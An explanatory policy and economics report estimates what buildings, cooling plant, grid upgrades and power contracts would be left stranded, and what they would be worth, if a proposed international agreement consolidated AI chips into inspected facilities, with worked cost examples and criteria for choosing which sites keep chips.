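# Stranded data-center buildings, power contracts and grid upgrades after AI chips are removed

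## What moving AI chips would leave behind

An AI data center is a building that supplies electricity and cooling to AI chips, processors used mainly to train and run AI models. Some researchers have proposed an international agreement that would gather these chips into a limited number of inspected sites, which they call consolidation. A site that lost its chips would keep almost everything else, including the building, cooling plant, electricity contracts and grid connection, and somebody would still have to pay for these, possibly for decades.

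Electricity reaches a large site over a high-voltage line and passes through a substation, which lowers the voltage. Transformers and switchgear distribute it across the site, and batteries and backup generators supply power during outages. The shell, meaning the building without its electrical, cooling and computing equipment, encloses halls of racks, which hold servers with several chips each. Nearly all the power turns into heat, which pumps, pipes and chillers must remove continuously.

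The servers at a hypothetical site, called the "example site" below, draw 200 megawatts (MW). Its operator reserves 250 MW from the local utility, which is the site's contracted capacity. The extra 50 MW covers cooling, losses and some margin. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the example site would hold about 200,000, or more if its chips are newer. The operator has a 14-year contract with the utility, and the chips leave after year 4.

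### Why gather the chips at all

A government that agreed to limit AI training would want evidence that its rivals were complying. Chips are the obvious thing to watch, because the largest training runs need thousands of them and few companies can make them. But outsiders cannot reliably check from a distance what today's chips are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that inspectors need physical access, and that concentrating chips in declared facilities is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them. Chips in known places are also easier to disable if a country breaks the deal.

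This reasoning depends on the lack of secure on-chip controls, which may be temporary. Scher and colleagues think these controls need another two to five years of development, and that engineers could then retrofit chips already being tracked in one or two more years. If so, an emptied site, which still has its building, cooling and power connection, might be allowed chips again before its power contract runs out.

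Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found chip consolidation in only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others rely on measures such as inspectors, chip registries, licensing and limits inside the hardware, which could in principle work without moving the chips.

### The fullest draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They published the draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI published an article-by-article *Summary* in May 2026. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

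Article V covers any networked or co-located group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country must locate and inventory these groups, consolidate them into declared facilities, and submit a register of them. Every later transfer needs 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so an operator could not clear a hall quickly by scrapping its chips.

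An appendix to the same draft gives a slower timetable. Authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and take until year 2 to find the rest. Scher and colleagues also concede that moving the chips could take longer than finding them, since the receiving facilities may first have to build more capacity. The two timetables are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the 120 days are the legal deadline and the two years are a forecast of how long it would take to find the last small clusters. A site owner would have to plan for the 120 days.

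Under these terms, the example site would probably keep its chips by default, because the draft lets large data centers stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors can monitor them. The chips that must move are mainly in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, such a cluster draws no more than about a megawatt, so losing one would have little effect on a utility.

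The large costs would come from two other provisions. One requires chips to be removed from any facility that authorities cannot adequately secure or monitor. The other requires a country to move its chips into even fewer facilities if the Technical Body asks. Article V sets no notice period for such a request, no limit on how many sites it may close, and no rule on who pays for what stays behind. The draft does include the possibility that governments may buy chips outright or offer owners subsidized electricity, and its notes mention compensation under the US Constitution's Takings Clause.

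No such agreement exists. Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeat this in the July 2026 conference version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals of this kind as conceptual or in early negotiation.

Governments have so far agreed on much less, and on nothing that would move AI chips. At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, saw no major breakthroughs in the outcome. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to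 keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

Policy signals within the United States conflict. President Trump has combined a voluntary safety pact with support for more data centers (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Consolidation therefore looks remote. But a 14-year power contract signed in December 2026 runs until the end of 2040, and policy could change in that time.

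### Chips running, switched off or gone

If an agreement came into force and the chips kept running on site under monitoring, the site's electricity demand might barely change, because the draft allows operators to keep running existing AI models and to carry out smaller training runs. It also lets the Technical Body restrict the chips' speed, or the connections between them, so that inspectors can tell permitted work from prohibited training. These restrictions could lower the load, and operators of a site designed for very large training runs would have to find other uses for it. The building would still be used as a data center, though Article V calls on countries to avoid housing ordinary computers beside AI chips in declared facilities. According to the notes to the article, this separation is not strictly necessary and may be undesirable, since it could be more trouble than monitoring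 a mixed site.

The chips may instead stay in place, powered off. If inspectors cannot be sure enough of what the hardware is doing, Article VII requires the operator to turn it off and inspectors to keep verifying that it stays off. MIRI's summary describes this rule more broadly than the draft does, as a shutdown of the whole facility. Powering off the chips would cut demand at the example site from more than 200 MW to perhaps a few, for lighting, security and humidity control. The racks would still fill the halls, so no other tenant could move in, and the operator would keep paying for guards and unused contracted capacity. For a landlord, this may be worse than losing the chips. It is also the easiest outcome to reverse, since the equipment is still there if inspectors later find a way to verify what it is doing.

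Removing the chips cuts local power demand about as much as switching them off would, but it also frees the halls. That helps only if another user wants that much power and cooling. The load moves with the chips unless the owner destroys them or leaves them off. Servers that drew 200 MW at the old site will need about 250 MW of capacity at the new one. A country could end up paying for grid equipment at both sites, with the equipment at the old one unused.

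### How a utility's spending becomes a stranded cost

In much of the United States a single utility owns the local wires, and regulators decide what it may charge. Say the utility spends $100 million on lines and substation equipment for the example site. It pays the builders at the start, with borrowed money and shareholders' money. The regulator checks that the spending was prudent and adds it to the rate base, the investment on which the utility may recover its cost and earn a return. From then on, customers' bills have to bring in each year:

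*operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)*

If the utility's $100 million investment has a 40-year life, depreciates by the same amount each year and earns a 7% return, it adds $2.5 million of depreciation and $7 million of return to what customers owe in the first year, before taxes and operating costs. Each year's depreciation reduces the rate base, so the return falls slightly every year. When the chips leave after year 4, the utility has recovered $10 million of its investment and still has $90 million to recover.

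Even if the site had run for its full 14-year contract, $65 million, nearly two-thirds of the utility's investment, would have remained unrecovered. The utility was counting on a renewal, a new customer or its other ratepayers (the customers whose bills cover its approved costs) to pay the rest. Removing the chips makes the shortfall larger and brings it forward by ten years.

Only part of the remaining $90 million is stranded. A stranded cost is the part of a past investment or binding commitment that neither the expected user's payments nor a new use covers. If the operator's remaining contract payments cover $30 million of the balance, and a factory that takes over the connection covers another $40 million, the stranded cost is $20 million. Unless a government pays it, regulators must decide how much the utility may collect from ratepayers and how much its shareholders must absorb. Stranded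 costs exclude costs that stop when the load stops, such as fuel.

The operator's $30 million protects the utility but does not make the wires useful. Many utilities now secure such payments in advance through large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very large customers. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom* points out that utilities are most exposed when they build before customers have committed. The essay considers a collapse in AI investment, not a treaty, but losing its biggest customer would affect a utility's accounts in much the same way in either case.

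Data-center companies often also sign power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts with power plant owners. In one form, the buyer takes the plant's output at a fixed price. In another, no electricity changes hands, and the two sides settle the difference between a fixed price and the market price. If the fixed price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $35, the buyer pays the owner $15. If the market price is $60, the owner pays the buyer $10. These payments don't depend on whether any chips are running. A buyer that takes the electricity must still pay for it after the chips are removed, but it can usually resell what it no longer needs, so it stands to lose roughly the gap between the fixed price and the market price.

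### Short-lived chips, long-lived wires

The chips are the most expensive part of the data center and among the first to wear out or become obsolete. Scher and colleagues estimate their life cycle at only a few years. The other figures below are typical ranges, except those from the example site's contract, and individual assets vary a good deal.

| Asset or contract | Typical life or term | Left after year 4 |
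|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A few years | Little |
| Cooling and electrical plant | 15–25 years | 11–21 years |
| Power purchase agreement | 10–20 years | 6–16 years |
| Example site's utility contract | 14 years | 10 years |
| Shell | 40 years or more | 36 years or more |
| Transmission line | 40 years or more | 36 years or more |

In normal times this mismatch is harmless, because the operator replaces the old chips and keeps using the same halls and wires. At five years per generation, a 14-year contract relies on about three generations of chips. A Heatmap essay describes a financial risk even without a government order, because tenants may have to re-equip several times within a single lease. Contract lengths can also differ. According to the same essay, Oracle has leased a data center for 15 years to support OpenAI, but OpenAI's payments to Oracle run for five. A removal order would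 stop the replacements after the first generation, when the long-lived assets have hardly begun to pay for themselves.

The agreement might also help existing chips hold their value for longer. Chips lose value quickly in large part because Nvidia now releases a better model every year. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more powerful or efficient AI chips, which could slow these releases and give owners more reason to move their chips than to write them off.

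### A government order and an ordinary closure

When a data center closes for reasons other than a treaty, the owner usually sees the closure coming, gives the notice its contracts require, and looks for another company with similar needs. The most valuable successor to an AI tenant is another AI tenant, which can reuse the power and cooling almost as they are.

Under the draft, that successor could not install more than 16 H100-equivalents unless the authorities that had just emptied the site accepted it as a monitored facility. A tenant with ordinary servers could still move in, but many landlords would be competing for such tenants at once. The 120-day deadline may be long enough to truck servers away, but it leaves very little time to convert a building or bring in a factory. Several closures in one utility's territory would also leave the utility with more unused equipment and fewer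 large customers to share the cost.

Grid connections are scarce and valuable today, which should help. Heatmap suggests that governments buy the connection rights of stranded sites and attract manufacturers to them, but acknowledges that it is unclear which industries could use a one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) connection and that newcomers may pay far less than technology companies did. Much of the competition for grid connections also comes from other AI data centers, so an order that emptied existing sites would remove many of the bidders.

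A government can choose which sites close and when, which is an advantage over a market crash. It could close sites in stages, or keep chips where the unpaid grid costs are highest. Scher and colleagues consider a staged approach for a different reason, to give inspectors time to build capacity, but warn that it would also give countries more opportunity to hide chips.

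## Listing what remains at a site and estimating its value

A government needs to know what each site contains, and what those things are worth without the chips, before it can close sites in a sensible order or compensate anyone. The owner's asset register and contracts contain most of this information. A government can also draft a rough list from outside, as the research group Epoch AI does for its public database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that satellite images usually show the cooling units, backup generators and substation, and that air-quality permits often give the number and power of the generators. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site's computers can draw from the type, number and size of its cooling units. Where it had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

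A list made this way has gaps. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, permits go out of date, and photographs don't show who owns a chiller. Meta, for example, is overseeing construction of the Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but the investment firm Blue Owl Capital will hold 80% of it, according to MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026), a report on property sales.

The inventory below covers a typical grid-powered site. The useful lives are approximate, and who owns each item varies by deal.

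| Item | Usual owner | Typical life | Can the owner move and sell it? | Main costs while idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Operator or landlord | Unlimited | Only in place | Property tax, fencing |
| Shell | Operator or landlord | 40 years or more | Only in place | Tax, insurance, roof repairs |
| Transformers, switchgear, cabling | Operator or landlord | 15–25 years | Yes, but cabling only as scrap | Inspections |
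| Batteries | Operator or landlord | 5–15 years | Yes, but they age in storage | Charging, fire protection |
| Cooling plant | Operator or landlord | 15–25 years | Chillers and pumps yes, pipes as scrap | Water treatment, corrosion control |
| Backup generators | Operator or landlord | 20–30 years | Yes | Test runs, fuel care |
| Substation | Utility, operator or both | About 40 years | Yes, to a buyer at the same voltage | Inspections, standing losses |
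| Fiber | Telecom company or operator | 20 years or more | Rarely | Access fees |
| Permits | Operator | Varies | Not to another site | Fees, reports |
| Power contracts and leases | Operator and its counterparty | 10–20 years | Only if the contract allows a transfer | Minimum payments |

Companies' own accounts use even wider ranges of useful life. Equinix, which ran 255 data centers at the end of 2025, depreciates buildings over 12 to 60 years and core systems over 3 to 40 years. It must also return many of its leased sites to the landlords in their original condition. At those sites, the list should include the cost of removing pipes and cables as well as their value.

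### The cost of keeping it idle

Maintaining an empty site costs little compared with building one. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts the yearly running cost of a 30 MW cloud data center, excluding electricity, at $7.1 million in Spain and $10.6 million in the UK. Much of this pays for staff, most of whom would leave once the chips were removed. Maintenance costs $1.5–2 million a year, security $0.1–1.3 million and property tax $0.1–1.5 million, depending on the country. Insurance in Europe adds $0.2–0.8 million.

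Not all of these costs grow with a site's power capacity. The cost of guards depends on the gates and fences, and the cost of maintenance depends on the number of machines. For the example site, a reasonable guess is $8–26 million a year, assuming the owner stops most repairs, halves preventive maintenance, keeps a small crew and uses 2 MW for lighting and humidity control. This excludes the power contract, which probably costs much more. An owner could save a little by selling the batteries first, since they age even when idle and KPMG reports that insurers are examining lithium-ion systems more closely.

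### What a site costs to build

Epoch AI currently estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that its servers and network equipment can draw. Of that, $26 billion is for the servers and network equipment. The other $12 billion, or $12 million per MW, pays for the building, its electrical and cooling plant, the land and the utility works.

A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a rate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Epoch AI counts 1.14 watts of IT power for each watt that the servers draw, so the older rate equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The change in the rate is therefore almost entirely due to the change in units, and sites have probably not become cheaper. Both rates also work out at roughly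 $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and losses.

Other estimates for a complete site differ mainly because of the servers. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for sites with Nvidia's GB200 systems, while Nvidia's own figure was $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure anticipated more expensive generations. The server maker Foxconn expects up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. If that total includes its 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, about $15 billion is left for everything else. Bernstein's breakdown also implies about $15 billion, so the value of what stays behind varies much less between estimates than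 the total does.

Several property and construction firms publish construction costs that exclude computing equipment. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* gives prices by city, and Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) covers new sites in North America. The table uses that guide's numbers as reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs analysis, gives a cost range for the newest AI designs.

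| Source | Cost per MW | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Turner & Townsend | $9.5 million in Charlotte to $13.3 million in Silicon Valley | Air-cooled building and plant, without land, utility works, site works or professional fees |
| KPMG | About $10.2 million in Spain | Cloud building and plant, without tenant fit-out, substation or fiber |
| Epoch AI | $12 million | AI building and plant, with land and utility works |
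| Lee and Greenbaum | $15–20 million | Next-generation AI sites with denser racks |
| CRE Daily, from Cushman & Wakefield | $8.9–23.3 million | Complete new site, with land and contingencies |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates include. Land makes up 7% of Cushman & Wakefield's total and contingencies another 16%, while Turner & Townsend's *Methodology* excludes land. Figures that cover similar things agree quite well. Turner & Townsend's price for Madrid is $10.0 million per MW, and KPMG's for Spain is $10.2 million. Epoch AI bases the building cost in its model of a one-gigawatt site on Turner & Townsend's US prices, so those two sources are not independent.

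Construction costs also depend on the build date and cooling method. Cushman & Wakefield found that costs per MW had risen 21% since late 2024. In the United States, Turner & Townsend finds that liquid cooling, which most new AI servers need, adds 7–10% to construction costs. In a liquid-cooled site, the shell and architectural work take 9% of construction spending, mechanical plant 33%, electrical plant 48% and the contractor's own costs and fees 10%. In an air-cooled site, the shell's share is 14% and the mechanical share 22%. The mechanical and electrical plant at an emptied AI site therefore accounts for most of the construction cost, and the building for a small part.

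### The example site

The example site is a liquid-cooled data center in the United States with 200 MW of computing equipment, including network switches. In this scenario, the authorities order the chips removed after year 4 because they cannot adequately secure the site. The operator owns the land, the building and everything inside. The figures below exclude the utility's $100 million investment.

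At Epoch AI's current rates, the site cost $7.6 billion. Of that, $5.2 billion bought the computing equipment, which goes to a monitored facility, and $2.4 billion bought the land, building and plant, which stay behind. If the 200 MW covered the servers alone, the older rates would apply, and the site would have cost $8.8 billion, with $2.8 billion of that staying behind. But by Epoch AI's usual allowances for network equipment and cooling, the site would then need more than 270 MW from the utility. Its contracted capacity is 250 MW, so the lower figures fit better.

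Splitting the $2.4 billion requires some assumptions. Cushman & Wakefield's 7% share for land gives about $170 million. This estimate allows another $80 million for fiber and the operator's part of the substation. That leaves $2.15 billion, or $10.75 million per MW, which is close to Turner & Townsend's prices for Atlanta or Columbus with the liquid-cooling premium added. Applying Turner & Townsend's percentages to the $2.15 billion gives $190 million for the shell, $710 million for mechanical plant, $1.03 billion for electrical plant and $220 million for the contractor.

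### Original cost and book value

The $2.4 billion is what the site originally cost. Its book value is that cost minus the depreciation the owner has charged so far. Land does not depreciate. If the owner depreciates the shell over 40 years and the other assets over 20, four years of depreciation come to $427 million, and the book value is about $1.97 billion.

Emptying the site does not automatically reduce this figure. Under US accounting rules, as Equinix describes them, a legal change or a change in how a company uses an asset can trigger a test. The company compares the site's book value with the total cash it expects the site to bring in, without discounting later receipts. It must write the site down to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay, only if the book value is higher.

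Suppose a buyer would pay $800 million for the emptied example site, and the owner forecasts $2.1 billion of net income from it over 30 years. The book value stays at $1.97 billion, but if the forecast drops to $1.9 billion, the owner must immediately write off $1.17 billion. Deciding to sell the site would also force a write-down, because accountants value assets held for sale at no more than their fair value minus selling costs. Compensating owners at book value would therefore favor those with optimistic forecasts.

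### Resale value of the parts

If nobody wants the site intact, the owner can remove and sell the equipment, then sell the land and shell. The recovery rates below are assumptions, not market prices, and are calculated after removal and transport costs. Two-thirds of electrical spending and half of mechanical spending are also assumed to have gone on equipment that a crew can remove. The relative sizes of the generator, transformer and battery rows follow Bernstein's cost shares.

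| Part of the example site | Original cost | Low recovery (assumed) | High recovery (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | $170 million | $68 million (40%) | $170 million (100%) |
| Shell | $190 million | $19 million (10%) | $95 million (50%) |
| Backup generators | $280 million | $70 million (25%) | $196 million (70%) |
| Transformers and switchgear | $230 million | $46 million (20%) | $138 million (60%) |
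| Batteries and their power electronics | $180 million | $9 million (5%) | $45 million (25%) |
| Cabling and electrical installation | $340 million | $0 | $17 million (5%) |
| Chillers, pumps and cooling towers | $350 million | $35 million (10%) | $140 million (40%) |
| Pipework and mechanical installation | $360 million | $0 | $18 million (5%) |
| Contractor's costs and fees | $220 million | $0 | $0 |
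| Operator's substation equipment and fiber | $80 million | $12 million (15%) | $40 million (50%) |
| **Total** | **$2,400 million** | **$259 million (11%)** | **$859 million (36%)** |

Even in the high case, almost two-thirds of the money spent is lost. About $920 million went on installation, cabling, pipework and the contractor, and a buyer of used equipment pays almost nothing for these.

Generators hold their value best because they are fairly standard, and backup units run only for tests and outages. New ones take 60 to 100 weeks to arrive, according to CRE Daily, and prices for generators and motors rose 33% between December 2021 and early 2026. At that rate, a generator that cost $1 million new in December 2021 would cost $1.33 million new in early 2026. If age lowers its price by 20%, and removal, transport and the dealer's margin take a third of what remains, the seller gets about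 $0.71 million.

Pad-mounted transformers, the smaller outdoor units, have waits of 68 to 113 weeks, and medium-voltage switchgear has waits of 38 to 63 weeks. Both must match the buyer's voltages and layout, so the assumed rates are a little lower. Cooling equipment has risen in price nearly as much as generators, but its buyer needs a similar heat load and water temperatures. The land is hard to value without knowing what happens to the grid connection. Cushman & Wakefield reports that the price gap between land with power and land without it is widening sharply.

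The high case suits a single closure in today's market. Developers are waiting for this equipment largely because they are building so many data centers. If an agreement removed the chips from many AI sites, developers would also cancel many equipment orders for new sites, and used generators would reach the market just as the waiting lists shrank. The low case is therefore safer for planning when many sites close at once.

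### Value in the next use

A buyer who can use the site as it stands may pay more than the parts would sell for separately, because the buyer can reuse the pipes, cables and installation work. The most such a buyer should pay is the cost of building an equivalent site, minus the cost of converting this one, plus the value of starting sooner.

A cloud company that needs 100 MW for ordinary servers would spend about $1 billion to build a new site, based on Lee and Greenbaum's estimate of roughly $10 million per MW for traditional cloud sites. If converting half of the example site costs $200 million, the company could pay up to $800 million for it and be no worse off than if it built new. That is about three times the low estimate for the parts, but slightly less than the high one. The other half of the site would still be empty, and the cooling plant might not suit ordinary servers.

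### Why original cost is a poor guide to the loss

The loss from a removal order is the site's value just before the order minus the most it is worth afterwards. The amount the owner paid for the site is not directly part of this calculation.

Market prices can differ greatly from cost. According to MSCI, more than a third of US data-center sales in 2024 were priced below $2.5 million per MW. In 2025 fewer than a tenth were, and the most common range was $10–15 million per MW. Part of this shift surely reflects a different mix of buildings. The Hyperion deal implied just over $15 million per MW. At $15 million per MW, the example site would have been worth $3 billion before the order, $600 million more than it cost. If it is worth $800 million afterwards, the owner has lost $2.2 billion.

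The site might also have lost value without the order. Lee and Greenbaum report that data centers designed less than two years ago may have too little power and cooling for the next generation of chips. If this had already cut the example site's value to $1.5 billion by year 4, the order would account for only $700 million of the loss. The earlier $900 million drop from the original cost would be a business loss that the owner would have suffered under any policy. A government paying compensation would want a valuation from before the order, and preferably from before rumors of it.

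### Selling the parts or waiting

Dismantling a site is hard to reverse, and Scher and colleagues estimate that secure on-chip controls might let AI chips return in three to seven years. Whether to wait before dismantling depends on how likely that return is and how much the parts would sell for today.

Suppose that after five years an AI operator would pay $2 billion for the intact site, that the parts would lose half their value in the meantime, that upkeep costs $20 million a year and that money costs 7% a year. If *p* is the chance that chips return, waiting is worth, in millions of dollars:

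*[2,000 × p + half of today's parts value × (1 − p)] ÷ 1.07⁵ − 82*

The $82 million is five years of upkeep in today's money. Waiting beats an immediate sale only if the chance of chips returning is above about 57% with the high recovery of $859 million, or 19% with the low recovery of $259 million. Owners would thus have most reason to keep their sites intact when many close at once. The calculation leaves out the utility contract, which could make selling the better choice if giving up the site also ended the monthly bills.

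## Choosing which sites keep chips and checking that the others are empty

The loss from a removal order depends first on which sites it empties, because two data centers with the same number of chips can have very different unpaid grid costs and chances of finding another user. The choice of which facilities to monitor therefore determines most of the loss. Scher and colleagues sort sites by the number of chips and by how well authorities can secure them, but Article V of their draft has no criterion for the costs a site would leave unpaid.

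### The size limits in megawatts

An appendix to the draft allows data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to become monitored facilities in place, if their owners can install the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 must move. The appendix gives no rule for clusters in between. Authorities would start monitoring these mid-sized clusters by day 10, and the passages on relocation mention only the smaller ones, so the mid-sized clusters would probably stay unless their security was inadequate.

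Epoch AI estimates a cluster's peak power demand by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82, to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then by 1.14, to cover cooling and losses at a typical AI site in 2023. An H100's rated power is 700 watts, so each one needs:

*700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1,450 W*

The upper limit is therefore about 14.5 MW and the lower one about 1.5 MW. For recent Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 instead, mainly because it uses the cooling load at peak operation rather than a yearly average. This raises the power estimate, while newer chips lower it because they do more computing per watt. The last two rows below divide Epoch AI's power figures for real sites by their computing capacity.

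| Basis | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips, average cooling | 1.5 MW | 14.5 MW |
| H100 chips, peak cooling | 1.7 MW | 17 MW |
| Five largest AI sites today, before cooling | 0.8–1.3 MW | 8–13 MW |
| Google's Omaha site as projected for 2028, before cooling | 0.4 MW | 4.4 MW |

Omaha is a close match for the example site. It has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power today, and Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. If chips keep improving at close to that rate, a limit set in H100-equivalents will correspond to less and less electricity.

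On any of these measures, the clusters that must move are tiny compared with the 99 large AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, which average about 159 MW of IT power. The draft would mostly remove chips from places like company server rooms and university computing centers.

The total load that would move is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites in its database in September 2026 held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the other 56% must be in large sites that the database doesn't yet cover. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and can together use a significant amount of power.

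Larger sites cost less per chip to secure because many security costs are fixed. If guards, cameras and inspectors cost $3 million a year at any site, that is $300 per chip each year at a site with 10,000 H100s and $3,000 at a site with 1,000. The higher figure is about a tenth of what an H100 cost in 2025.

The same arithmetic could settle whether to move the chips from clusters that fall between the limits. A cluster of 5,000 H100s has about 6.4 MW of computing equipment, and at Epoch AI's $12 million per MW its building and plant cost about $76 million. Ten years of security at $3 million a year costs $21 million in today's money, at a 7% discount rate. If moving the chips would waste more than about 28% of the building and plant's value, guarding them where they are would be cheaper. This assumes there are enough trained inspectors, and their number may be the real constraint.

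The case for moving small clusters could grow stronger if developers learn to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, because small sites would then need monitoring as much as large ones. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume as a precaution that this will happen.

### What could empty a large campus

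The example site holds twenty times as many chips as the upper limit, so it would lose them only under one of the draft's other provisions.

A site is most likely to be rejected for inadequate security, but the draft doesn't say how to judge whether security is adequate. A data center in a building shared with other companies would be hard to guard. If a site is next to a military base, the host government might not want foreign inspectors there, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Scher and colleagues add that some large sites may eventually have to move gradually away from population centers.

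A request for further consolidation could empty campuses that had passed every security check, but there may be nowhere to put their chips. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have 4.4 GW of its 15.7 GW of IT power, and the other 94 average 120 MW. Emptying ten average-sized sites from this second group would require about 1,200 MW of spare capacity elsewhere, nearly as much as Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Unless the chips were switched off and stored, the country would have to build new halls while good ones stood empty. Concentrated ownership might help a little, because each large owner could combine its own campuses before renting space from a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

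A country that quits the agreement must give 12 months' notice, during which it must either move its covered chips abroad to a place that the United States and China approve or make them permanently inoperable. All its large AI data centers would become emptied sites within that year. The notes to the draft mention keeping key AI infrastructure in third countries as a stronger guarantee against withdrawal.

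Destroying the chips is the worst case for stranded costs, because no other utility gains their electricity demand. Owners would also recover little from the servers, since the draft bans salvaging or reselling server components without permission.

### Criteria for keeping a site

A host site has to be easy to reach. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any covered cluster within 12 hours. The site also needs a perimeter that guards can control, which favors a single-operator campus with its own fence and few entrances.

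A site that receives chips from elsewhere also needs spare power and cooling. Each cluster of 1,000 H100s takes about 1.5 MW, so 10 MW of spare capacity would hold six clusters. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. An operator could fill the rest with more chips only if it capped the chips' power, because they may all run hard at the same time.

Remaining contract obligations also belong on the list, because they can be the deciding factor between sites that suit inspectors equally. For example, two hypothetical campuses, East and West, each have halls and a grid connection for 200 MW of computing equipment but use only half that capacity. Both are close to an international airport, and the authorities want all the chips in one place. Choosing either campus means moving 100 MW of equipment and leaves inspectors with one full campus and one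 empty one. East is new and remote, while West is older and has nearby companies that want its power.

| Invented figures | Close East | Close West |
|---|---|---|
| Utility investment not yet recovered | $90 million | $40 million |
| Covered by the operator's remaining payments | $30 million | $10 million |
| Covered by a new user of the connection | $10 million | $25 million |
| **Utility costs stranded** | **$50 million** | **$5 million** |
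| Owner's investment not yet recovered | $1,900 million | $900 million |
| Covered by the site's next use | $500 million | $700 million |
| **Owner's costs stranded** | **$1,400 million** | **$200 million** |
| **Total stranded** | **$1,450 million** | **$205 million** |

Keeping the chips at East avoids more than $1.2 billion of stranded costs and takes the same inspection effort. Even if guarding East cost $20 million a year more for ten years, that would add only about $140 million in present value.

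Authorities that look only at what ratepayers would owe could choose the wrong sites to close. Operators' remaining payments reduce that amount, so these authorities would tend to close the sites with the strictest contracts and leave their operators paying for unused wires.

Ranking sites by unpaid costs also creates a bad incentive. A company that expected an agreement could commit to pay less of the utility's investment, which would make its site more expensive to close. Authorities could limit this by basing the ranking on contracts and accounts from before the negotiations began.

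### Turning a data center into a monitored facility

A site that keeps its chips needs equipment its designers probably did not plan for. Scher and colleagues mention tamper-proof cameras and bandwidth limiters, and suggest that companies install them before the agreement starts so that inspectors only have to check them. Seals and locked enclosures would show whether anyone had opened a rack or removed a chip. Inspectors would also compare the chips with a register of serial numbers, which each country must update at least every 90 days.

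Bandwidth limiters cap the data that can pass between groups of chips. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly in a large training run, but a model that answers users' questions can usually run on a small group. A cap can therefore block large training runs while allowing most everyday use. Inspectors can also make a rougher check with power meters, by comparing a hall's consumption with what its declared chips should draw for the permitted work.

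A host site would probably need offices for inspectors, a secure room where they can review code and data, and somewhere to keep their equipment. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first. The full draft also requires US and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations, which is about a week's work for 16 H100s. The inspectors may review the code and data but may not take storage devices away.

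The computers that do the checking are harder to arrange. An owner won't want a rival government to copy its AI models, and the rival won't trust a report from the owner's machines. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that puts narrow-purpose verification hardware inside each data center and uses a separate data center, verified by both sides, to analyze sensitive evidence without revealing it. The separate center would need a building, power and cooling. Part of an emptied site might provide these, if both sides could satisfy themselves that the building was clean.

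Little of this would be ready by the draft's 120-day deadline. Harack and colleagues judge that countries cannot yet verify rules about data-center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mostly on guards, cameras and their own presence. If the authorities accepted this as adequate monitoring, nearly all large campuses would keep running. If not, they might have to switch off or empty many of them in the first few years, though some could reopen later. This decision would probably affect stranded costs much more than either size limit.

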